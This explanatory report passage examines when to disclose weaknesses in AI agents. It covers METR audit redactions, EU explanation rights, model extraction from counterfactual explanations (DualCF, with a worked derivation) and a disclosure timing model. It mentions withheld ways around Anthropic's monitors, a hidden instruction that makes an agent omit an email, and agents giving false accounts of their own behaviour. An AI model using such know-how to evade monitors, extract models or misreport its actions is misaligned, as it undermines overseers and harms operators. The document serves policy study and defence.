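METR's agreements have come to let it report whether redactions affect its conclusions. In the November study, it could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it.

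A list of what was removed is even more useful. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, explained that the redactions covered details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. None of them affected the conclusions. A reader can judge from this that little is missing. But METR found some of the November redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

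Reviewers can also assess the redactions. Anthropic said it had removed text from a 2025 pilot report if publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. It showed the removed text to METR and an internal team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. This is a good test of whether a redaction hides dangerous or embarrassing information, but METR has not always applied it.

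| Report under review | What METR saw beyond the public version | What METR did about the missing material |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 pilot | All the redacted text | Anthropic asked it to comment on the redactions |
| Anthropic, February 2026, automated research | Additional non-public material | Did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate |
| Anthropic, August 2026, misalignment | The internal version of the report | Disclosed that withheld examples made the monitoring look weaker |
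| Anthropic, August 2026, automated research | The private version and extensive internal data | Described the redactions that mattered to its conclusions |

The third row contains the most valuable kind of statement for a reader who can't see the evidence. Auditors should state whether the withheld material makes the agent look safer or more dangerous than the public version does. If they write only that some evidence is missing, readers won't know whether to worry more or less. Such a statement would rarely help an attacker, and a developer that blocked it would struggle to argue that it was protecting the public.

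Sharing restricted findings with more recipients can help when one auditor's assurance is not enough. METR has proposed sharing risk information in tiers, with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, according to a summary by PulseAugur. It acknowledges that disclosure duties could leak competitive information or discourage developers from looking for risks. Each new recipient must also keep the information confidential. METR (2026) sorts its own information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

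A redaction can also have an end date. Describing a way to disable a monitor is dangerous while the method works, but once the developer has closed the gap, the description mainly helps other developers check for the same mistake. SB 53 requires companies to keep the unredacted text for five years but doesn't require them to publish it afterwards. A stronger rule would require companies to publish each redacted passage after a repair or a set period, unless an independent reviewer agreed that it was still dangerous. Descriptions of gaps in the monitoring of AI agents might need a longer delay, because later models could learn from them where to look for new gaps.

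## When the law requires an explanation

An operator can't always keep an explanation private. In the European Union, people can often demand to know why an automated system turned them down for a loan or a contract. From December 2027, the makers of many AI systems will also have to warn their customers about known weaknesses. Both kinds of disclosure could give attackers useful information.

### A refused phone contract

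A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to give a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found CK not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the check.

The order was based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 lets people find out whether an organisation is processing their personal data and get a copy of it. If a computer alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them, they are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

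Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. It had also sent CK a score that indicated very good credit, which did little to explain the refusal. It claimed that any further information was a trade secret. An Austrian federal court ruled against the company in 2019. The Vienna city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although it had disclosed nothing further.

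CK went to another court in Vienna, which appointed an expert. The expert thought CK should get the data used, the mathematical formula, the value the company gave to each of CK's details, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also thought CK should get a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, to check the answer. Someone with all of this could have rebuilt much of the scoring system.

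In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to CK's data. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step would meet this requirement, and the complexity of the system did not excuse the company from it. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

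Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. CK's might have read, "With one fewer unpaid bill, you would have passed." The main purpose of the right is to help people contest decisions, and a counterfactual is much more useful for that than a formula.

The words "actually applied" would matter a lot if a language-model agent made the decision, because such agents can produce plausible but false accounts of their own behaviour. An operator that passed on the agent's account without checking it could break the law, even if the customer found the account clear.

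### An outsider decides what stays secret

A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, according to the Court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exception.

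Under this procedure, as with a restricted audit report, a few officials read everything and the person affected may get only part of it. The GDPR binds the authority's staff to secrecy, even after they leave. The Vienna court also pointed to the EU's trade secrets directive, which lets judges restrict access to documents and hearings to a few people and issue a redacted version of their decision for everyone else.

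The main difference is who decides what to redact. Anthropic chose what to remove from METR's November study, and California's law leaves the choice to developers. In a GDPR dispute, someone with no stake in the company reviews the material and decides. This process can be slow. More than five years after the federal court ruled for CK, the case was still going back to Vienna for a decision on what the company had to hand over.

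The ruling doesn't deal with a company that withholds an explanation because it would help attackers. Such a company could argue that the weakness is a trade secret, or that an attack would harm other customers, whose rights the GDPR also protects. It would probably have to make that argument to the authority instead of refusing to answer.

The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, these were still under negotiation after the EU finished amending its AI Act in the summer of 2026.

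### What the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a second right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision seriously affects someone who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even if the decision wasn't fully automated.

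Article 86 covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, in fields such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, it exempts the safety components of road traffic systems, essential digital networks, and utilities such as water and electricity. An attack on such systems could do great damage, although the guide doesn't give that as the reason for the exemption.

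Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the right to an explanation. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems.

Article 13 is more relevant to exploitable weaknesses. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to give the organisations that use it, called deployers, instructions that describe its limits. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must state the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that deployers can expect, and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect these. They must also cover foreseeable misuse that could endanger people.

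A duty like this would help the second hospital from the previous section, which couldn't protect its delivery robot because nobody had told it about the yellow tape. The manufacturer might have to write in the manual, "The robot may leave its route if someone covers or moves floor markings." The hospital could act on that warning, but so could a thief who got hold of the manual, and a manual that goes to every customer is hard to keep secret.

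Article 13 doesn't specify how precise such a warning must be, or how soon a provider must revise the instructions after learning of a new weakness. A provider could try to satisfy the requirement with "performance may vary with floor conditions", which is too vague to help the thief exploit the weakness or the hospital guard against it.

### When the duties start

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. The table combines its dates with those in A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

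| Duty | Who receives the information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR explanation | The person the decision is about | Already applies |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person the decision affects | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| AI Act, Article 13, for Annex III systems | Deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 13, for AI in regulated products | Deployers | 2 August 2028 |
| Equivalent rules for machinery | To be set by the Commission | By 2 August 2028 |

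Lawmakers did not postpone Article 86, so it took effect with the rest of the Act in August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The amended text doesn't make clear whether Article 86 covers those systems in the meantime. A company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. A rejected job applicant could reply that Annex III already lists recruitment systems, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted it to start later.

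Older systems may be exempt for much longer. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the new rules start, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

This could discourage repairs. Suppose a provider learns that its old recruitment system has an exploitable weakness. If retraining counts as a significant design change, fixing the weakness this way would subject the system to all the duties for high-risk systems, while leaving the weakness in place would not. Whether retraining counts probably depends on how much it changes the system.

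### Does an explanation help people cheat?

Companies should want some of the behavior they call gaming, even though they often object that people who know how a system decides will game it.

Suppose a lender accepts anyone whose estimated risk of default is below 10%. It refuses two applicants at 12% and gives each an explanation. The first learns that a credit card debt counted against them and pays it off. Their estimated and real risk both fall to 8%. The second learns that their postcode counted against them and reapplies using a cousin's address. Their estimated risk also falls to 8%, but their real risk is still 12%.

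The first applicant has adapted honestly and become a good customer for the lender, while the second has exploited a weakness. If 1,000 people copied the second applicant, the lender would expect 80 defaults and get 120. Some applicants fall in between, such as one who pays off a debt the day before applying and borrows the money again a week later.

The postcode, like the robot's yellow tape, usually goes with the right answer but is easy to fake. The lender could check addresses or stop using postcodes. The objection is therefore a good reason to be cautious about features that are easy to fake, but not to refuse all explanations.

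Most of the evidence that explanations help defeat a model comes from attackers with far more freedom than a refused customer. For example, the opponent that Wu and colleagues trained using importance scores could practise for millions of steps. A refused customer gets one explanation and might have to wait months before applying again.

### Copying a model from its explanations

An attacker could also use explanations to build a copy of the model and search the copy for weaknesses, as Proofpoint's exposed scores made possible. Counterfactual explanations, the kind the Court suggested, are especially useful for this. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) attacked models trained on real-world data without seeing inside them. Even with few queries, they built accurate copies that closely matched the originals' decisions.

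A simple model shows why so few queries can be enough. Suppose a lender multiplies each of 20 numbers about an applicant by a weight, adds up the results, and accepts anyone whose total is above a threshold. If each possible application is a point in a 20-dimensional space, a flat boundary separates the acceptances from the refusals.

An attacker who sees only "yes" or "no" can start with one accepted and one refused application and repeatedly test the point halfway between them. Ten queries locate the boundary along that line to about one part in a thousand. Determining the whole boundary takes 20 such points, so the attack needs about 200 queries.

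Now suppose the lender answers a refused application x with the nearest application that would have passed, x′. The shortest route to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the weights w are proportional to the difference between the two applications:

w ∝ x′ − x.

Since x′ also lies on the boundary, the attacker learns the boundary's location as well as its direction from one explanation instead of 200 queries.

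Real models are rarely this simple, and a helpful explanation changes one or two details, not all 20. An explanation that changes one detail reveals a single point on the boundary, so the attacker would need 20 such explanations, which is still a tenth of the work required without them.

With more complicated models, an attacker trains the copy on both the original queries and the counterfactuals. The counterfactuals lie very close to the boundary while the queries often lie far from it, so the copy's boundary can end up in the wrong place. *DualCF* (2022) corrects this by also requesting the counterfactual of each counterfactual, which provides training pairs close to the boundary on either side. It produced faithful copies with far fewer queries than earlier methods.

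These attacks assume that the attacker can choose the queries. The GDPR doesn't provide that choice, because each explanation follows a real decision about a real person. Someone who wanted 1,000 explanations would have to find 1,000 refused customers willing to share theirs. A website that instantly explains its answer to any invented application is much riskier, and the law doesn't require anyone to build one.

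*DualCF* also suggests some defences. A company can watch for suspicious patterns of queries, or explain how a refusal could become an acceptance but never the reverse. It can also add superfluous features to the model and its explanations to mislead attackers, but this would mislead honest customers too, and the company would struggle to show that it had described the procedure it actually applied.

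### One decision or the whole policy

The GDPR entitles CK to an explanation of one result. A map of the whole policy, showing every situation in which the system can fail, would be far more useful to an attacker, but neither the GDPR nor Article 86 requires a company to publish one.

For an agent, however, explaining one decision can reveal a weakness that people can exploit wherever the agent operates. If the hospital explains that the robot turned the wrong way on Tuesday because a mat covered the yellow strip, anyone can try covering the strip at another junction. Other applicants learn much less from an explanation of CK's refusal, because the refusal depends on CK's own records. The risk depends largely on whether the explanation identifies something in one person's file or something a stranger can interfere with.

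### Agents that decide nothing about a person

A patient whose medicines end up at the loading bay probably can't use either right to an explanation, because the robot made a navigation error and nobody made a decision about the patient. The same is probably true when a hidden instruction makes a language-model agent leave an important email out of a user's summary. The user may suffer a serious loss, but the agent was sorting messages and made no decision about the user.

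People who deal directly with such an agent are entitled to less. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, providers must make sure people know they are interacting with AI. This notice does not explain why the agent acted as it did.

These rules can also start or stop applying to an agent as its job changes. The pharmacy's agent decides little about anyone if it only passes on delivery orders, but if it starts choosing which patients get their medicines first, its choices might affect them seriously enough for the GDPR to apply. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, with final ones due by August 2027. These may help with some borderline cases.

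The hospital's right to a warning is uncertain too. The robot is probably machinery, which the 2026 amendments moved out of the AI Act's full set of rules. The Commission must instead add requirements to the machinery regulation that reflect those for high-risk AI, including those in Article 13. The new requirements will cover AI that is a safety component or is itself a high-risk machine. Software that steers a heavy robot around patients may well qualify, since its failure could injure someone. It is harder to predict whether the manufacturer would have to warn the hospital about a fault that only causes the robot to deliver medicines to a thief.

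## Arguments for publishing and for withholding

Where no law decides the question, someone who finds a weakness in an agent has to judge whether publishing the explanation would do more good than harm. People have faced the same choice with locks, ciphers and software, and have reached different answers, largely because some defenders can act on a disclosure much faster than others.

### What decides who gains from publication

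In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe responded to an argument about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. OpenAI compared the staged release to the way people disclose software flaws they have found. Its critics also drew on software security, arguing that malicious people could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Shevlane and Dafoe thought people were applying conclusions from software security to AI without checking that they fitted.

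Shevlane and Dafoe assess publication by what it would change. Attackers gain little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway ("counterfactual possession"), if they can't understand it, or if it is only a small part of what they need. They gain most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it.

Defenders gain from disclosure if they didn't already know about the problem, an effective fix exists, and they can get it to everyone who needs it. Software largely meets these conditions, since programmers can often write a patch within weeks and many computers install it automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building, with ones that had no master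 key. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason was that criminals use AI to exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which nobody can patch. That reason doesn't apply directly to weaknesses in agents, because the agent is the target of the attack rather than the attacker's tool. But their questions are still useful, and the answers vary a lot between agents.

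| Question | Hospital robot | KataGo | CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could attackers find the weakness themselves? | Slowly, by watching | Yes, with the free weights and a lot of computing | Only skilled ones |
| Could they use it once told? | Anyone with tape could | Many Go players could | Skilled ones could, with the technical details |
| Is there a fix? | Cover the tape now, retrain later | Only for known attacks | Yes, probably for the software part |
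| How does the fix reach users? | Each hospital has to act | Users download a new network | OpenAI changes its own servers |

Publishing the robot's weakness would enable more people to exploit it than publishing either of the other two would, because hardly anyone could discover it but almost anyone could use it. That makes publication dangerous, but withholding it is dangerous too, because a hospital that hears about the weakness can cover its tape the same day.

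Different parts of a publication help different attackers. According to Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), code mostly helps people who could not have written it, and trained weights mostly help people who could not have afforded the training. Someone who finds a weakness can therefore publish the idea and keep the code private. Withholding code protects less than it did in 2020, because an attacker can now ask an AI model to write the code from a description.

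Ordinary software is harder to repair than the comparison with agents implies. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's role in finding and fixing software flaws, cites a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. It also notes that a patch for software on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. Repairs can therefore fail or spread slowly for both agents and ordinary software, though to different degrees.

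### Why secrecy is a poor defence

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) draw more optimistic lessons from computer security in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*. They start from Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule for military ciphers, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy steals it. Most security experts now reject "security by obscurity", which means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works.

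Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a system can slow attackers down. They object to relying on secrecy because it makes people feel safer than they are and shuts out the scrutiny that would improve the design. In a longer version of the paper, they add that the vulnerability is the underlying flaw, not the particular attack someone publishes, so hiding the attack leaves the flaw for others to find.

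Their main example is anonymised data. Organisations used to publish records with the names removed, and researchers showed, using data from AOL and Netflix among others, that they could still identify some of the people. Nobody found a general fix, but the demonstrations did a lot of good. Organisations seem to have become more careful about releasing such data, and researchers developed differential privacy, which allows exact reasoning about some of the risks. Publishing a weakness that nobody can fix may still help if people can stop relying on the flawed system.

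KataGo's history offers some support for both publishing and withholding. Public criticism improved the research, as Hall and colleagues would predict, but the obscurity of the program's weaknesses had apparently protected it for years, until somebody searched for them systematically.

Kerckhoffs's rule is also less useful to someone who finds a weakness than to someone designing a system. A cipher's secrecy depends on a key, which its users can change whenever they suspect a leak, but a trained policy has nothing like a key, and changing its weights means retraining it. If an agent is safe only while its weaknesses stay secret, its developer should have built a better one, but that doesn't help a hospital that already owns a robot the agent controls. Hall and colleagues report a widely held view among security experts that disclosure should happen in stages and eventually become public,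 and they don't recommend telling everyone at once.

They also list ways AI differs from the systems security experts are used to. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, so a full explanation of a fault might expose private records. The people in those records also have a stake in the disclosure, which makes it harder to decide whom to notify.

For explanations, the most important difference from security concerns the measures a system optimises. People who know a measure can game it, as the loan applicant did by using a cousin's address. Hall and colleagues see no good parallel in security, where a well-designed cipher works just as well after its inventor publishes its full design.

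### The debate about interpretability research

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have also debated publication, mostly over a different danger. Some fear that understanding networks better will help companies build more powerful AI before anyone can make it safe. They would share the most useful results only with people who promise not to use them that way. Others reply that research tools improve when many people use them, and that secrecy would hold back safety work most of all.

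Marius Hobbhahn argues that interpretability tools have a defender's advantage if people use them correctly, meaning that the tools do more to make AI safe than to make it powerful. He likens them to research on walls, which helps defenders more than attackers, and contrasts them with research on making viruses more capable, which helps attackers more. But he adds that the advantage is clearer for general methods, and that understanding one specific phenomenon very well may give defenders almost no advantage.

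Hobbhahn was not writing about attackers, but the same distinction is useful for exploitable weaknesses. EDGE is a general method that any developer can use to find faults in an agent. A ranking of one deployed robot's critical steps is useful only to people concerned with that robot, including anyone who wants to rob it. The case for publishing is therefore stronger for the method than for the ranking. Even so, keeping the ranking private mainly protects agents that attackers can't freely record or query, because attackers can apply the published method to the others.

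A commenter under Hobbhahn's post argues that once a tool for inspecting AI is online, people should assume that a hostile AI trained on internet text knows how the tool works and how to mislead it. Anthropic left the ways around its monitors out of its public risk report for a similar reason. Delaying publication by 90 days does little against this kind of attacker, because the text will still be online when a developer trains the next model.

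### How often someone else finds the same weakness

People often defend publication by saying that someone else would have found the weakness anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe accept this argument when the other finders are attackers, but not when they are researchers who might publish first. If ten research groups each publish because one of the other nine might, the finding becomes public even if all ten would have preferred to withhold it. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

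Before AI models could search for software flaws, it was fairly uncommon for different people to find the same flaw independently. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes a 2017 RAND study of flaws that a private group had kept secret. The chance that someone else would discover a given flaw was 5.7% in a year and under 1% in the first 90 days, though the collection was small and perhaps unusual. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rate of 12.7% among more than 2,600 flaws, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), which examined reports about Chromium and Firefox, attributes part of this variation to how easy the flaws are to find and how long developers take to patch them.

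Several open-source developers report far more duplication. Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, wrote in April that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw while it was still secret. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026) estimates that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* guide now says to treat bugs found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find them at the same time, often on the same day. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*, the duplicates had made the project's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable".

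The kernel developers still ask finders not to publish a reproducer, the code or steps that trigger the bug. They assume the bug's existence can't stay secret, but see a benefit in making attackers work out how to trigger it.

Other evidence suggests that AI models often find different flaws. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the security company Echo had three models search the same three projects. Of the 121 potential flaws, 100 were found by only one model, and just one was found by all three. Two experiments that ran models repeatedly help to reconcile this result with the kernel developers' experience, which it seems to contradict.

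Repeating the same search tends to find the same flaws again and to miss many others. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran each model twice on the same software, and between 35% and 83% of the confirmed flaws that a model found in either run turned up in both. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), repeated searches produced 324 findings of unfixed flaws, but these covered only 125 different flaws. The main evaluation found 58 of 228 flaws that Microsoft had fixed over the previous nine months.

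How the finder discovered a weakness is therefore a useful clue to whether others will. If the finder pointed a popular model at public code, others will probably find the weakness too. Rediscovery is less likely if the finder needed unusual access, as UK AISI's testers did when they read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors. Nobody seems to have measured rediscovery rates for agents. The rate for an agent with freely available weights is probably closer to the Linux kernel's, and the rate for the hospital robot is probably closer to that of RAND's collection.

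Duplicate reports also come from people who report flaws, so they don't show how many attackers found the same ones. Lbath and colleagues found that the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attacks did not change noticeably in 2026. This doesn't show how many attackers rediscovered flaws either, since they may keep those flaws to themselves.

### A simple timing model

A small calculation illustrates how the chance of rediscovery interacts with the time a repair takes. Nobody has fitted it to data on agents.

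Suppose a finder tells only the developer, who needs T months to fix the weakness. Meanwhile, attackers rediscover it at a constant rate of r per month. The chance that they know about it after t months is 1 − e^(−rt). Adding up this chance over the whole repair gives the expected time for which attackers know of the weakness before the fix:

exposure = T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r.

If the finder publishes immediately, attackers know about the weakness from the first day, and the exposure lasts until it is fixed. In this model, publishing is better only if that exposure is shorter than the exposure under secrecy.

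With r = 0.1, attackers have about a 10% chance of finding the weakness in any month. If the private repair takes three months, the expected exposure is about 0.41 months. Immediate publication therefore shortens the exposure only if it brings a fix within about 12 days.

| Rediscovery rate per month | Exposure with a 3-month repair | Exposure with a 24-month repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (close to RAND's figure) | 0.02 months, or 16 hours | 1.4 months |
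| 0.1 | 0.41 months | 14.9 months |
| 0.5 | 1.45 months | 22.0 months |

Secrecy protects users much better during a short repair than during a long one. If attackers discover a weakness at a rate of r = 0.1 per month, they would on average know about it for 14% of a three-month repair but 62% of a 24-month one. This matters for agents because retraining can be slow and may not work. KataGo still lost to new versions of the cyclic attack about 17 months after its first repair.

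The rediscovery rate is unlikely to stay constant, however. Herr and colleagues found that for Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries happened within a month of the original disclosure. Quick repairs may explain some of this pattern, since people stop reporting a flaw once it is fixed. But if other people find easy weaknesses early and almost never find hard ones, a weakness that has stayed secret for six months is probably hard to find. The constant-rate model then overstates the danger of waiting for a long repair. For example, if only 20% of weaknesses were ever rediscovered, the average exposure during a 24-month repair could not exceed 4.8 months.

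### Users who can protect themselves

In the model, only the developer's fix protects anyone. But a hospital can cover its tape without waiting for the manufacturer, and including this in the model can reverse its answer on whether to publish.

Suppose that after publication some hospitals cover their tape within three days (0.1 months), while the others do nothing and wait three months for the fix. With r = 0.1, publication reduces average exposure only if at least about 90% of hospitals cover their tape. If the fix takes 24 months, 38% is enough, because secrecy would have protected the hospitals for a much smaller share of the wait.

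Averages don't show who benefits, though. In the 24-month case, publication might protect 40% of hospitals almost immediately and leave the other 60% exposed for the full two years. The exposed hospitals are likely to be the ones with the fewest staff to read security notices. The manufacturer could avoid much of this harm by warning its customers privately, if it knows who they are and none of them leaks the warning.

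### Developers who act only under pressure

The repair time may also depend on whether the finder publishes. If publication makes a repair two and a half times as fast, roughly the effect in the 2010 study of CERT/CC's records, immediate publication shortens exposure only when attackers have more than about a two-in-three chance of finding the weakness during a private repair. The private repair would have to take more than 11 months to reach that threshold at r = 0.1, or a little over two months at r = 0.5.

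A private report with a deadline can lead to less exposure than either secrecy or immediate publication. If a developer would need ten months to fix a weakness in private and r = 0.1, the expected exposure is 3.7 months under secrecy and four months under immediate publication. If a 90-day deadline makes the developer finish in three months, the expected exposure falls to 0.41 months.

A deadline works only if the developer was slow by choice. It can't produce a defence that nobody knows how to build, and rushed fixes can cause new problems. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) describes outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and other large organisations in November 2026, which suggested that the rush to patch was breaking things. A hurried repair to an agent could do similar damage. The runner that Wu and colleagues retrained, for example, began losing to ordinary opponents.

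### Fixes that only partly work

In the model, the danger ends when the fix arrives. But if half of all fixes fail and a second attempt takes another three months, a finder who publishes the details when the first fix appears adds an average of 1.5 months of exposure. At the 7% failure rate from software, the added exposure is only about six days.

The risk that a repair will fail is a reason to keep the details private for longer after the repair. It is not a reason to prefer immediate publication to a private report, because a failed repair does the same harm if the finder published at the start. But outside testers may be the ones who discover that the repair failed, as they were with KataGo. Giving the details to a few independent testers before publication would keep some of the benefit of outside testing.

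With ordinary software, this extra secrecy may achieve little, because attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from the patch. Bagnall therefore argues for coordinating repairs so that everyone can install them at once. But when an agent runs on its developer's servers, attackers never receive the old and new versions to compare. They can still test the repaired agent, but keeping the explanation private makes them work harder than they would with a published patch.

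### Attackers who differ in skill and intent

The model also assumes that all attackers are equally harmful, and that one attacker who knows the weakness is as dangerous as thousands. Rediscovery usually gives the weakness to one person or group, while publication gives it to everyone in the Goldilocks zone. If publication made attacks 100 times as harmful per month, publishing would be better in the first example only if the developer fixed the weakness within about three hours, rather than 12 days. If publication doubled the harm, the limit would be about six days.

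The real multiplier is very uncertain. In the study by Bilge and Dumitras, attacks increased by a factor of between 2 and 100,000 after disclosure. The multiplier also depends on what the explanation reveals. Publishing the robot's reliance on yellow tape could create many new attackers, while publishing the unusual activity in KataGo's layer 26 would probably create very few.

Many people who rediscover a weakness are harmless. If only one in ten is an attacker, a total rediscovery rate of 0.1 per month means a rate of 0.01 for attackers, and the expected exposure during a three-month repair falls from 12 days to less than a day and a half. The duplicate reports that trouble the kernel developers are therefore weaker evidence for immediate publication than they seem.

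The case for withholding is weaker if an attacker already knows the weakness. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a contributor warns that developers may be keeping a flaw secret while a criminal is using it. Users are then exposed until the flaw is repaired, and secrecy prevents them from protecting themselves in the meantime. Secrecy may still keep other attackers out, so the finder could warn users and tell them how to protect themselves without publishing the full method of attack.
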